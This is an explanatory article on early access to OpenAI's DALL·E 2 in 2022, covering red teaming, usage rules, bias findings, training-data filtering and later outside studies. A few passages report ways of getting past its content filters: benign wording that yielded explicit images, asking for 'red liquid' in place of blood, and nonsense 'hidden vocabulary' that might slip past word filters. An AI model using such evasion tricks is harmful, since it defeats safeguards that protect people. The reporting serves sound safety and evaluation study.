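# Early researcher access to OpenAI's DALL·E 2 in 2022

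## Who got early access to DALL·E 2, and on what terms?

DALL·E 2 is a system that makes pictures from written descriptions. The American company OpenAI announced it on 6 April 2022 as the successor to the first DALL·E from the year before. A user types a sentence and within seconds gets several new images that fit it, which can look like photographs or oil paintings. One neural network turns the sentence into a string of numbers that represents the content of a picture. A diffusion model then starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image with that content remains, and further networks enlarge the result to 1024 by 1024 pixels. Users could also describe a change to part of an existing picture, or ask for variations on it. One early user, whose notes appeared as *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, found it superb at food, animals and jewellery, but unable to spell and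 prone to swap the features of two characters in the same scene.

OpenAI let selected outsiders use DALL·E 2 before putting it on sale, partly so that they could look for bias, ways to misuse it and wider social effects. There were three routes to access. OpenAI recruited an external red team before the announcement, and it set aside a small number of places for researchers in the "research preview" that followed. It also promised longer-term access through the Researcher Access Program, a standing scheme for its models in general.

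A 2023 US executive order defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", a definition quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). An external red team consists of people from outside the company, but usage varies on whether the company has to invite them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) uses the term only for outside researchers who test systems already open to the public, and distinguishes this from OpenAI's invitation-only testing before release. Before DALL·E 2 was announced in April 2022, only invited testing was possible because the public had no access to the system.

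*DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations*, by Pamela Mishkin, Lama Ahmad, Miles Brundage, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry, is the source of much of what outsiders know about DALL·E 2's early users. It is a system card, which is a developer's published account of a system's risks, tests and safeguards. The system includes the model and the filters, rules and interface around it.

The policy behind the arrangement is structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines this as a developer keeping the AI system to itself and letting people have "controlled, arm's length interactions" with it, usually over the internet. The developer has to restrict what users can do and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering the system. Researchers normally get sampling access, which means they can send prompts and look at the images but cannot inspect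 the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the pictures it learned from. They can count how often a request for a nurse produces a woman, but this access isn't enough to find out why.

### From 23 testers to open sign-up

OpenAI began with a red team, inviting 23 external researchers in February 2022 to look for flaws, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). On 6 April it announced DALL·E 2 and opened the research preview to at most 400 people. On 18 May, Jang wrote in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) that OpenAI would add up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist. A paid beta replaced the preview on 20 July, when the company began inviting a million people (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). SiliconANGLE (2022) reported the end of the waitlist on 28 September. By then more than 1.5 million people were making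 over two million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

Access grew faster between the May announcement and the beta than the announcement suggested. At 1,000 people a week, OpenAI would have added 9,000 users in nine weeks, but ETCentric's *Legal Questions Loom as OpenAI Widens Access to DALL-E*, relying on TechCrunch, put the total above 100,000 around the start of the beta. Jang had written that OpenAI hoped to raise the rate as its confidence in the safety system grew, and it evidently raised it a lot.

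Access was scarce only briefly. The tightest restrictions lasted six weeks, and less than six months after the announcement, anyone in a supported country with an email address and a phone number could sign up. Any advantage early researchers had was in the spring of 2022.

### The three routes

The external red team got access first and had the narrowest task. OpenAI chose the members and asked them to find problems that it could fix or plan around before release. Ahmad and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, say the company's external red teaming of its most advanced models began with this exercise; it had made only preliminary risk assessments of the language model GPT-3 and the programming model Codex. One of the team's main suggestions, to restrict the first release to trusted users, shaped the next stage of access.

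Despite its name, the research preview included few researchers. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* reported that OpenAI employees held 200 of the 400 places. Another 165 went to "company friends", a group that included board members, a few people from Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), and friends and relatives of the staff. Ten went to creative professionals. That leaves 25 places for researchers, about 6% of the total, or one in eight of the places not held by employees.

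The system card also gives the figure of 25 researchers at the time of writing, with a few more to come. In it, OpenAI described the aim of these researchers as red teaming. The company had invited 23 red teamers in February and counted 25 researchers in April. Most likely, the researcher places in the preview at first went largely to those red teamers, with a few additions. If so, scholars who wanted to pursue their own questions had almost no way in before the waitlist began to move in May.

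Later descriptions of the early group make it sound more scholarly than it was. In the timeline that OpenAI (2022) published in September, the preview opened to "200 artists, researchers, and trusted users". The number is correct if employees are excluded, but only 35 of the 200 were artists or researchers. On the day the beta began, Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?* (2022), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, described the testers as mostly researchers, academics, journalists and artists. That cannot be true of the April group, but it may be true of the many thousands admitted from the waitlist in May, June and July. No comparable breakdown of those later users seems to exist.

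The Researcher Access Program, which was never specific to DALL·E 2, lets researchers apply to OpenAI for subsidised use of its models. OpenAI describes the program's subject as the responsible deployment of AI and its effects on society. In connection with DALL·E 2, Analytics India Magazine reported that OpenAI would support long-term research through the program by granting access to the "underlying model".

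That phrase could mean the weights, the model without the filters applied to ordinary users, or the same sampling access for longer. The last seems most likely because the program usually grants API credits, which are prepaid use of a model through its programming interface. But DALL·E 2 had no public programming interface in April 2022. SiliconANGLE noted that it still had none in late September, when OpenAI was testing one with a few customers. OpenAI released a public version in November. Unless the company made special arrangements, the program's ordinary grants could not have paid for DALL·E 2 images until seven months after the announcement.

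Researchers got access to DALL·E 2 because OpenAI picked them for the red team, because their turn came on the waitlist, or later because they signed up like everyone else. There is no sign of a dedicated research program with its own call for proposals and list of the researchers accepted.

### What users had to agree to

During the preview, people could use DALL·E 2 only for non-commercial purposes, Vox reported. OpenAI automatically stamped every image with a small bar of coloured squares, a watermark that Engadget mentioned in its report on the announcement, *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produces fantastical images of most anything you can imagine*. OpenAI also asked users not to share photorealistic images that included faces. Jang presented this as a temporary measure while the company worked on the system's biases, and it remained in force when the preview widened in May. The rule was a small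 nuisance for most users, but it meant that someone studying how the system depicts women or Black people could publish a count of the faces without being able to show them as evidence.

NPR, which had access during the preview, also reported that OpenAI limited users to 50 images a day to reduce the load on its servers. If applied as reported, this limit would have severely hampered any bias audit, a study that generates many images from controlled prompts and measures how groups of people appear in them. An audit of 100 occupations with 100 images each needs 10,000 images, which would take one person 200 days.

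The limit of 50 images a day may actually have been 50 prompts, though. The same story says that beta users could make 50 free images in their first month, whereas OpenAI's announcement gave them 50 credits, each good for a prompt that returned four images. The reporter may well have confused images with prompts in both places. The totals also cast doubt on a limit of 50 images. Users had made over three million images by 18 May, but four hundred people making 50 a day for six weeks would have produced only 840,000. Either the limit counted prompts, or it did not apply to everyone, or it was introduced late. If it counted prompts, at four images each, the imaginary audit would take one person 50 days, which is slow but possible, and several people working together could do it in a couple of weeks.

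*Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) provides the fullest text of the rules. It reproduces the content policy and terms of use as they stood on 20 July 2022, the first day of the beta, so the wording may differ from what the April users saw. The policy barred users from trying to create, upload or share anything that was not "G-rated" (the American film rating for all ages) or that could cause harm. It then listed eleven categories, including hate, violence, sex, deception, politics and health. The entry on hate covered "negative stereotypes", and the one on politics covered ballot boxes and protests. OpenAI could delete prompts and suspend or ban an account for any violation.

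Under the terms, which OpenAI withdrew in November 2022, the company also owned every image. Users had exclusive rights to reproduce and display the images they made, but could lose those rights by breaking the rules. Unless the use was clearly illegal or abusive, OpenAI promised to give them written notice and a chance to fix the problem first. Two other clauses matter more to researchers than to illustrators. One banned reverse engineering, which is uncomfortably close to what researchers do when they try to infer a system's hidden workings from its outputs. The other allowed OpenAI's staff and contractors to read users' prompts. A research team's prompts reveal its experimental design, so OpenAI could follow a study of its own system while the study was still under way.

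### Why the content policy got in the way of research

The rule against harmful images also restricted research into how well the system enforced it. With sampling access, a researcher could measure how reliably the system refused to make fake news photographs of a war only by requesting such photographs many times, in different words, and counting the requests that succeeded. Each request the filter caught was a violation that moved the account closer to suspension, and each one that got through produced an image the researcher was not supposed to make and might lose the right to reproduce. The policy forbade the attempt as well as the result, and neither the policy nor the terms had an exception for research.

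As a result, the better the filter works, the more warnings a tester collects and the sooner the test ends, so a study would be easiest to finish if the filter hardly worked.

Grimm's first prompt, in late July, was for a crucified pope in the style of the painter Francis Bacon. It brought a warning that further violations might lead to automatic suspension. Grimm concluded from other users' Reddit posts that tens of warnings in as many minutes would usually end an account. This is thin evidence for an exact threshold, and Grimm's essay is openly angry, but the warning itself is not in doubt. NPR also described it, in a story that explained how users could get around the ban on images of blood by asking for "red liquid".

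OpenAI presumably allowed its red team to enter forbidden prompts, since the team could not have done its job without them. It could have allowed others to do the same, but only after vetting them, because an automatic filter cannot tell a scholar who asks for an image of a fake riot from a propagandist who does. Exempting anyone who claimed to be doing research would have encouraged false claims. That is a reason to let outsiders apply for an exemption, but DALL·E 2 had no process for doing so in 2022.

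OpenAI also withheld the training data from outsiders, including the red team. Academic researchers complained to NPR that this made it impossible to assess what was driving the stereotypes in the images. In the same story, Jang said that the share of women in the system's pictures fell markedly when OpenAI removed sexual images from the data. That filter was meant to protect women. An outsider who could only generate images could have noticed that women were scarce, but could not have traced the shortage to the filter.

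### OpenAI's reasons for starting small

OpenAI's main argument for limiting access was that it could monitor a small group. According to Analytics India Magazine, the company capped the group at 400 users so that people could review the images and study potential misuse. It expected to learn about the risks before many more users arrived. Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that developers cannot foresee much of what will go wrong, so they benefit from early "contact with reality".

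The claim about human review needs qualification. Three million images in six weeks is about 70,000 a day, and people are unlikely to have looked at more than a fraction of them. In May, Jang described a two-step system in which software flagged suspicious images and people checked the flags. Fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly were flagged, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared all three million, there would have been at most about 450 confirmed cases, which reviewers could certainly handle. But the low rate is weak evidence of how strangers would behave, because these users were employees, friends of employees and invited experts, who all had a valued account to lose.

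NPR also reported a fear that too many users at once would overwhelm the servers. Brundage told Vox that some researchers inside OpenAI were keen to release the system because they saw competitors catching up, a motive for early release that has little to do with safety.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) offers some retrospective support for the view that keeping the model behind an interface prevented harm. It lists the safeguards, including filtered training data, blocked celebrity names, registration and suspensions, and notes that researchers later got past some of them to produce sexual content. Yet it finds no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2 successfully and at scale to make sexual images of particular people without their consent. This supports structured access as a whole, but it is weaker support for the limit of 400, because the interface and filters stayed in place after that limit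 ended.

OpenAI acknowledged, according to Analytics India Magazine, that it had not granted access to the preview in an inclusive way and that this might favour certain groups. It still judged limited access to be "overall right" at the start. One can accept that judgement about the size of the group and still object to its makeup. Human review did not require OpenAI to give 165 places to company friends, because it could have given 100 of those places to outside researchers and had the same number of people to watch.

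The preview was more cautious than OpenAI's release of GPT-3. A limited set of vetted developers and companies could build commercial products on GPT-3 while scholars were still probing it for bias, such as its tendency to associate Muslims with violence. In 2021 a Vox reporter asked Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, whether that order made sense. Agarwal said OpenAI's strategy had been to let commercial use and bias research happen in parallel, and that "maybe that should change for future models". It did change with DALL·E 2 for fifteen weeks, until 20 July 2022, when OpenAI began to charge for extra images and gave users full commercial rights, including rights to the pictures they had made during the preview.

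## What did the red team find, and what did OpenAI change?

In May 2022, WIRED spoke to about half of the 23 members of the external red team. They said DALL·E 2 drew white men by default and sexualised women. Prompts about prisoners or angry men had produced eight images, all showing men of colour.

OpenAI already knew about the general pattern, since the pictures of lawyers and flight attendants that Vox used to illustrate the system's bias came from OpenAI's own system card. In a story Michigan Public carried in July, NPR reported that "lawyer" had at first produced images of mostly white men, and "nurse" only women.

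The red team's tests were small and exploratory, and did not measure how often faults occurred. Eight images are enough to make an even split unlikely, because if half of all such pictures showed white men, eight in a row without one would occur only once in 256 tries. But the true share of men of colour could still be 70% or 100%. Red teamers also choose prompts they expect to cause trouble, so their results are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see the same fault. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, told Vox in April that the industry had no standards for measuring bias in such systems.

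The eight images also show a stereotype only when compared with the images of lawyers, because the same system gave prisoners dark skin and lawyers light skin. Most people in the world are not white, so a system that picked men at random from the world's population would quite often produce eight men of colour in a row.

The Oxford researcher Hannah Rose Kirk found that the system defaulted to a Western setting unless the prompt specified another, and that its filter refused a request for a transgender couple. OpenAI presumably built the filter to prevent hateful images of groups such as transgender people, but it also blocked this request to depict them.

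Users had trouble diagnosing such refusals because the system gave no reasons. A Mozilla Foundation essay describes a rejected prompt containing the word "degradation". The writer could think of several rules the prompt might have broken, but the standard message named none of them. OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in a passage that appears in Centific's *A Solution to DALL·E 2's AI Bias Problem*. Its safety staff worked mainly in the United States and were hired partly for their English, which left them "less well equipped to analyze content across international contexts".

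According to Ahmad and colleagues, red teamers also found that harmless wording could get past the filter and produce sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before release.

### The advice on trusted users and on faces

OpenAI followed the red team's advice to start with trusted users, and gave many of the places to friends of the company.

OpenAI did not take the advice of several red team members to release DALL·E 2 without the ability to generate faces. This restriction would have left the system far fewer ways to default to images of white people, and would have prevented it from making a convincing portrait of a politician doing something the politician never did, but it would also have made the system useless for most pictures of people.

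OpenAI instead left the faces in and limited what users could do with them. Jang wrote in May that the company believed its request not to share photorealistic faces had been effective in limiting harm, but gave no evidence. By its announcement on 18 July, OpenAI was also rejecting uploaded images containing realistic faces and attempts to create the likeness of celebrities and politicians. In KQED's interview *The Cat Is Out of the Bag*, Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said the ban on uploading realistic faces was an effort to combat misinformation and disinformation about people.

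Neither rule changed the faces the system drew. The sharing rule kept biased pictures out of public view, but the person who typed the prompt still saw them. The upload rule made it harder to fake pictures of real people but did nothing about bias. The rules therefore partly addressed the concerns about deception held by members who wanted no faces, but did almost nothing about their concerns over stereotypes.

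OpenAI would have lost little revenue by leaving faces out during the preview, when it did not charge for images, though it would have struggled to sell an image generator without them in July. The better argument for refusing is that users cannot report biased pictures of people if the system will not make any, and OpenAI says such reports helped it design its July change. But the red team could have kept testing a version with faces while everyone else used one without, and there is no sign that OpenAI considered this.

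### Filtering the training data

Some of OpenAI's most thorough work was on DALL·E 2's training images. In a technical post, OpenAI described how it removed violent and sexual images from a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned images. For each category, it trained a classifier, a program that sorts images into kinds, on a few hundred images that belonged and a few hundred that did not. People then labelled images that were hard for the classifier to sort, and OpenAI retrained it on those labels.

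OpenAI set the classifier to err on the side of removing harmless pictures rather than keeping harmful ones. It reasoned that it could train a model on something new later, but that removing something the model had already learned would be much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the collection, and most of the removed pictures didn't break any rules.

To check the effect, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI image generator, one on the full collection and the other on the filtered one. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended, but it also sometimes produced fewer women. When OpenAI asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men.

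OpenAI suggested two causes. The collection may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased against pictures of women. Either would make the filters remove more pictures of women than of men. Word counts from the captions supported this, since filtering cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%.

Those percentages represent a small shift. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of their combined uses to just under 48%. That seems too small a change to make female chief executives nearly vanish. Perhaps the filters removed women disproportionately from particular kinds of picture, or the model exaggerated a slight imbalance. Either way, the word counts are only a rough guide to what users would see.

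### Correcting for the filter

To correct this, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. Its example was a collection of half dog images and half cat images. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, one dog remains for every two cats. Counting each dog twice restores the balance.

To do this without listing every affected category by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, having shown it equal numbers from both. Each image x then received the weight

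w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

where P is the probability that the classifier assigns. If it judges an image 80% likely to come from the unfiltered collection, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. In the example with the animals, dogs make up a half of the unfiltered collection and a third of the filtered one. A classifier that could only tell dogs from cats would therefore put a dog's chance of coming from the unfiltered collection at 60%, which gives a weight of 1.5. The same sum gives a cat 0.75, so each dog counts twice as much as each cat.

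OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier crude. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give every image the filter kept the same weight, so the weighting would have no effect. The method works because the classifier detects broad categories that filtering has made rarer, such as pictures of women.

The weights reduced the drop in the frequency of "woman" from 14% to about 1% and left "man" about 1% more common than before filtering. (OpenAI's sentence lists the two words in the wrong order, as its earlier figures show.) When OpenAI trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights, its pictures became much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts where bias had grown.

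The reweighting, however, corrected only the bias that the filter had added. The unfiltered model already drew too many male chief executives, and OpenAI treated that problem as outside the scope of the work. Even if the reweighting had worked perfectly on DALL·E 2, the red team would still have seen white male lawyers. The comparisons that OpenAI published used GLIDE models, so they do not show how many women DALL·E 2 drew before and after the correction.

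OpenAI had more success in preventing copying. Internal predecessors to DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced a training picture instead of making a new one. In a test with 50,000 captions from the training data, staff found a few hundred copies, nearly all of them simple graphics that appeared in the collection many times with slight variations. OpenAI removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the collection, trained a new model, and found no copies when it repeated the test. Human judges slightly preferred the new model's pictures. Copying was easier to fix than bias partly because everyone could agree on what a copy was, while OpenAI had no similar test for whether pictures of lawyers, for example, were fair.

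### What the May figures measured

OpenAI also monitored how people used the system during the preview. The figures Jang published on 18 May look reassuring, since confirmed violations made up at most one in about 6,700 of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly.

These figures leave out images that users viewed but did not download or share, and violations that the software missed. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how many it missed. The number of confirmed cases is also unclear. It would reach the upper limit of about 450 only if users had downloaded or shared all three million images made by then. But Jang wrote that confirmed violations led to deactivated accounts, and the preview had opened to only about 400 people, so probably either users downloaded or shared far fewer than three million images, or a few people accounted for many of the violations.

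More importantly, the figures have almost no bearing on the red team's main worry. A user who asked for a lawyer and got four white men had broken no rule, so the software had no reason to flag the result. The violation rate could have been zero even if DALL·E 2 had drawn every lawyer as a white man.

### Adding words to users' prompts

On 18 July, two days before it began charging for images, OpenAI addressed the stereotypes directly by announcing a technique to make pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It applied when a prompt described a person, such as a "firefighter", without specifying race or gender. OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked.

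OpenAI had left the model unchanged and was adding words to users' prompts, which users discovered almost at once. Image generators rarely produce readable text unless the prompt contains it, so people asked for someone holding a sign and left out what the sign should say. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the magazine that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, "with weights based on the world's population".

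OpenAI reported that, in an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The figure compares users' answers, so it does not mean that the images were 12 times as diverse or that the system had a twelfth of its former bias. OpenAI did not give the two rates, the number of users or the prompts. A rise from 2% to 24% would fit the claim, and so would one from 8% to 96%. If the figure is a simple ratio of two shares, the first was at most about 8%, which would mean that users hardly ever saw a diverse set of people in images from the earlier system, which OpenAI had been showing since April.

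Adding a race and a gender to prompts addressed some of the red team's findings better than others. It should have made the lawyers more varied. Most of the prisoners would probably still have been men of colour, since most men in the world are, but the contrast between them and the lawyers would have been weaker. However, the technique does not stop the system from sexualising women or setting scenes in the West, and it does not make a filter accept a transgender couple. Later in 2022, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* reported similarly uneven results from outside tests, with varied people in response to prompts about occupations but persistent stereotypes elsewhere.

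Critics called the change superficial. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist that it was "a sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased without changing the culture behind the training data. Offert and Phan (2022) argued in *A Sign That Spells* that OpenAI had fixed the user instead of the model. They also considered the change mainly self-serving and noted that it coincided with the product's commercial launch.

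Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder was more forgiving, telling The Daily Beast that the change was "better than nothing" and that one could argue the output is what matters. For many purposes this is right. Someone who needs a picture of a lawyer for a leaflet benefits from the variety however it is produced, and a complete repair of the training data was not available that summer. But the fix is superficial, so the model's original biases remain when a prompt does not trigger the added words.

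The secrecy is harder to defend, because OpenAI could have added the same words and told users. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI, complained that without such openness the public could not judge how much bias the model had inherited. Researchers could also no longer be sure that an image came from the prompt they had written. When New Scientist asked for access to run its own tests, OpenAI declined.

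### What was the red team for?

The technologist Marcelo Rinesi had the impression that the red-team exercise served to protect OpenAI from liability. One member of the team would speak only anonymously, for fear of retribution. Rinesi's impression doesn't prove bad faith, and the member's fear isn't evidence that OpenAI ever retaliated. But the fear is a reason for caution about the public record, because other members may have stayed silent, and WIRED reached only about half of the team.

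Lama Ahmad, who worked for OpenAI, gave a very different account to KQED in September. Ahmad said that before release the company had worked with people from universities and civil society organisations on disinformation, bias, violent content and harmful images of children. They had helped the company "to develop our mitigations and make sure that they were working". Ahmad had an obvious interest in saying this, but some of the record supports it. The red team's findings or recommendations led to both the limited first release and the stronger defences against sexual images.

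OpenAI did not credit the red team with all the later changes. In the May update, Jang thanked early users for helping to improve the safety processes and mentioned better text filters among the results. In July, OpenAI said that preview users' reports of biased images had "helped inform and evaluate" the new diversity technique. It presented the filtering, reweighting and removal of duplicates as its own research. The red team had described the white male default months before July, so it may well have influenced the diversity technique, but OpenAI did not mention the team in its announcement.

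OpenAI changed its filters after receiving the red team's reports, which it would not have needed to do if it had wanted only legal cover. But the record is consistent with the narrower suspicion that OpenAI followed the advice that was easy to follow and rejected the proposal that would have restricted the product most. The red team could make recommendations, but it could not delay the release or require OpenAI to explain why it rejected one.

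The preview only partly supports Brundage's argument that developers need to see real use to find the problems they cannot predict. Users sent in examples that OpenAI says it used, but when the preview opened, the system card already described the bias they would report. Vox objected at the time that the chance of finding more faults is a weak reason to launch when a company already knows about many.

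The system card also acknowledged the risk that by going ahead and showing what the technology could do, OpenAI might "motivate various actors to increase their investment" in it. Other developers were close behind. Hany Farid, an image forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that OpenAI had been thoughtful about its safeguards. But another company had since released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run without restrictions, and Farid's laboratory had a copy working within an hour.

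## What did outside researchers learn from DALL·E 2?

Researchers who used DALL·E 2 during the preview mostly tested how well it followed descriptions and whether its pictures could pass for photographs. The large studies of social bias came later, from people who seem to have had the same access as any customer. None of the main studies credits the Researcher Access Program. Authors who mention special access either thank OpenAI in a line at the end of the paper or say that one of them had an account.

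### Following a description

Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) ran one of the first academic tests of DALL·E 2, just after one of them received access. For *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, they wrote fourteen captions meant to expose the system's weaknesses, generated ten images for each, and judged by eye whether the images matched the captions.

For five of the captions, at least one image was fully correct, but no caption produced ten correct images. The system usually drew the objects when there were only two or three, but often got the relations between them wrong. When the researchers asked for a red ball on a blue pyramid, with the pyramid behind a car and the car above a toaster, all ten attempts failed. The caption "An old man is talking to his parents" never produced two people older than the man. The system did better than the researchers expected on some captions. For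 example, it correctly drew a maple tree in a New England January without leaves.

The count of five successes is a little generous. The paper's comments describe only three captions as unqualified successes, so the other two must be borderline cases, such as a pear in seven pieces that could not all have come from one pear. The captions were also chosen to be difficult, so the results don't show how often the system failed on ordinary requests.

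OpenAI's rules caused problems with two captions. The filter blocked one about a donkey and an octopus playing tug-of-war, apparently because it contained the word "war". The other, about a couple caught in the rain, produced photographic images that the researchers could not publish in case the people were recognisable, so they asked for an oil painting instead.

Conwell and Ullman published a more systematic test in August, *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022). They asked 169 people to judge images of 15 basic physical and social relations, and only about 22% of the images matched their prompts. This is stronger evidence than the fourteen captions because the prompts were simple and the judges had not written them.

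Later models depict relations much better. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) repeated the test on DALL·E 3, which improved on DALL·E 2 for every relation. For relations such as "on", "near" and "in", more than 80% of participants on average agreed that the image matched the prompt, compared with fewer than 40% for DALL·E 2. The early findings on relations therefore describe one generation of models. The 2025 test did not cover stereotypes, so it can't show whether they have also become less common.

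### Meaning in the gibberish

The text in DALL·E 2's images was usually nonsense. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, argued that the nonsense was not random. They asked for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", read the invented words in the picture and typed them back in as prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. A longer phrase produced insects and other pests about half the time, and combining it with the phrase for birds sometimes produced birds eating bugs.

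Their proposed explanation was that CLIP, the network that turns a prompt into numbers, happened to give "Apoploe vesrreaitais" numbers close to those for "bird". If so, they suggested, a user might be able to get a forbidden picture by typing nonsense that a word filter would not recognise, but they did not report trying this.

They also had doubts about their method. It often failed, and finding a phrase that worked consistently took a lot of experimenting. Even the phrase for birds sometimes produced flying insects when they asked for a different style. They could not rule out that some of the phrases contained misspelled words from other languages.

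"Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2" did not say how many phrases the researchers had tried, and anyone who tries enough nonsense phrases will eventually find some that repeatedly give similar pictures. Their interpretation of the farmers' conversation was also loose. The caption was about vegetables, and when one phrase produced pictures of birds, they suggested that the farmers were discussing birds that interfered with the crop. Almost any result could be explained that way. The narrower claim, that a few nonsense phrases reliably produce one kind of picture, has better support and is enough to justify the worry about filters.

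Daras and Dimakis thanked OpenAI for access "through the API", but developers in general could not use the API until 3 November, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). The two researchers may have meant the ordinary website. If not, OpenAI gave at least one research team API access months early, apparently without announcing it.

### Telling the images from photographs

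Among research on misuse, image forensics most clearly benefited from early access. Hany Farid thanked OpenAI for access in two papers, published in June and July 2022. The preview does not seem to have led to comparable research on wider social effects.

The first paper, *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (Farid, 2022), relied on the geometry of cameras. A camera with focal length f records a point at (X, Y, Z) at the position (fX/Z, fY/Z) in the picture. Dividing by the distance Z makes far things smaller, so parallel lines that run away from the camera appear to meet at one "vanishing point", as railway tracks do. Similarly, if there is one light source, lines drawn through each corner of an object and the matching corner of its shadow should meet at a single point.

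Farid generated 25 kitchens with tiled floors. In every one, the tiles had a consistent vanishing point, but the edges of the counter, which should have shared it, pointed elsewhere. In 25 pictures of three cubes on a sunny pavement, the shadows were never consistent with one sun. In 22 of 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur and its reflection in a mirror, the reflection obviously did not belong to the scene.

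Failing 25 times out of 25 is good evidence that the model usually fails on a given prompt, since that result would be unlikely if the true failure rate were below about 89%. Farid tried only a few kinds of scene in detail, but reported similar results with other prompts. The errors are useful to investigators because people tend not to notice them. Farid suggested that developers could deliberately add slight perspective errors to their images to make fakes easier to identify.

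The second paper, *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (Farid, 2022), has a less certain result. It compared 50 generated pictures of a concrete sphere in a garden with 50 photographs found online, using nine numbers to describe the light on each sphere. Typical lighting was similar in the two sets, with an R² of 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Farid then generated ten pictures with several spheres each and compared the light on five spheres within each picture. For these comparisons, R² was only 0.54 to 0.69, which suggested that the lighting could be inconsistent within a single scene.

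But the first figure compares medians over 50 images, which smooths out errors, while the second compares individual spheres. Farid also did not run the second test on real photographs, so some of the inconsistency may come from the measurement method.

Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, looked for the invisible statistical traces that generators leave in images. They thanked several funders, but not OpenAI. They tested detectors on 1,000 images from each of twelve generators, and DALL·E 2's traces were among the weakest. When they shrank and compressed the images, as social networks do, the best detector overall rated a fake as more likely to be synthetic than a real photograph about 91% of the time on average. For DALL·E 2, it did so 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Geometric errors, such as misplaced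 shadows, should survive this treatment better because compression does not move them.

### Bias audits after the preview

Jaemin Cho, Abhay Zala and Mohit Bansal published DALL-Eval, a set of tests for the reasoning and social biases of image generators, in February 2022, before OpenAI announced DALL·E 2. They suggested prompts for OpenAI to test the new system with, but OpenAI declined to show WIRED the resulting images. Outsiders couldn't see how such tests turned out until they could generate images themselves.

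For *A Friendly Face* (2023), Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi generated images in October 2022, after the waitlist had ended. Their prompts, such as "portrait of a threatening person", did not describe the person's appearance, so the system had to fill in sex, skin colour and age. The adjectives came from a psychological model of stereotypes and formed 16 pairs of opposites, such as "poor" and "wealthy". They generated 12 images per adjective and 24 for a plain "portrait of a person", a total of 408 each from DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. The three authors labelled every image themselves and averaged their judgements.

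DALL·E 2 drew mostly men, though words such as "alternative" and "traditional" produced women. Its range of skin colours was more balanced than the other two systems'. Some results contradicted the stereotypes the authors had expected, with words such as "untrustworthy" and "threatening" producing lighter skin in DALL·E 2's pictures. But "poor" tended to produce darker-skinned men in all three systems.

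The samples are small, and the researchers called the results preliminary. They made 27 comparisons across the three systems at the usual 5% significance threshold, so one or two could look significant by chance. The finding about "poor" rests on only 12 images per system, but it appeared in all three systems, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The most detailed audit is *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023). The researchers combined the phrase "Photo portrait of a" with each of 150 occupations, both alone and with each of 20 adjectives such as "ambitious" or "compassionate". They generated ten images for each of the 3,150 prompts with DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion.

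Invented people have no gender or ethnicity of their own, and the researchers did not want to label them by appearance. So they made a second set of pictures from 68 prompts that named an ethnicity and a gender, such as "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work", or left out one or both. Software converted each picture into a list of numbers and sorted the second set into groups of similar pictures. The researchers then matched every occupation picture to the nearest group.

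They measured variety by entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pictures in group i. With 12 groups, H is 0 if every picture falls into one group and about 3.58 if the pictures are spread evenly. DALL·E 2's occupation pictures scored 1.36, as varied as an even spread over two or three groups. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 2.30, equivalent to about five. When the prompts specified identities, however, the systems scored almost the same, at 3.35 and 3.40. DALL·E 2 could draw a wide range of people on request, but rarely did so by default.

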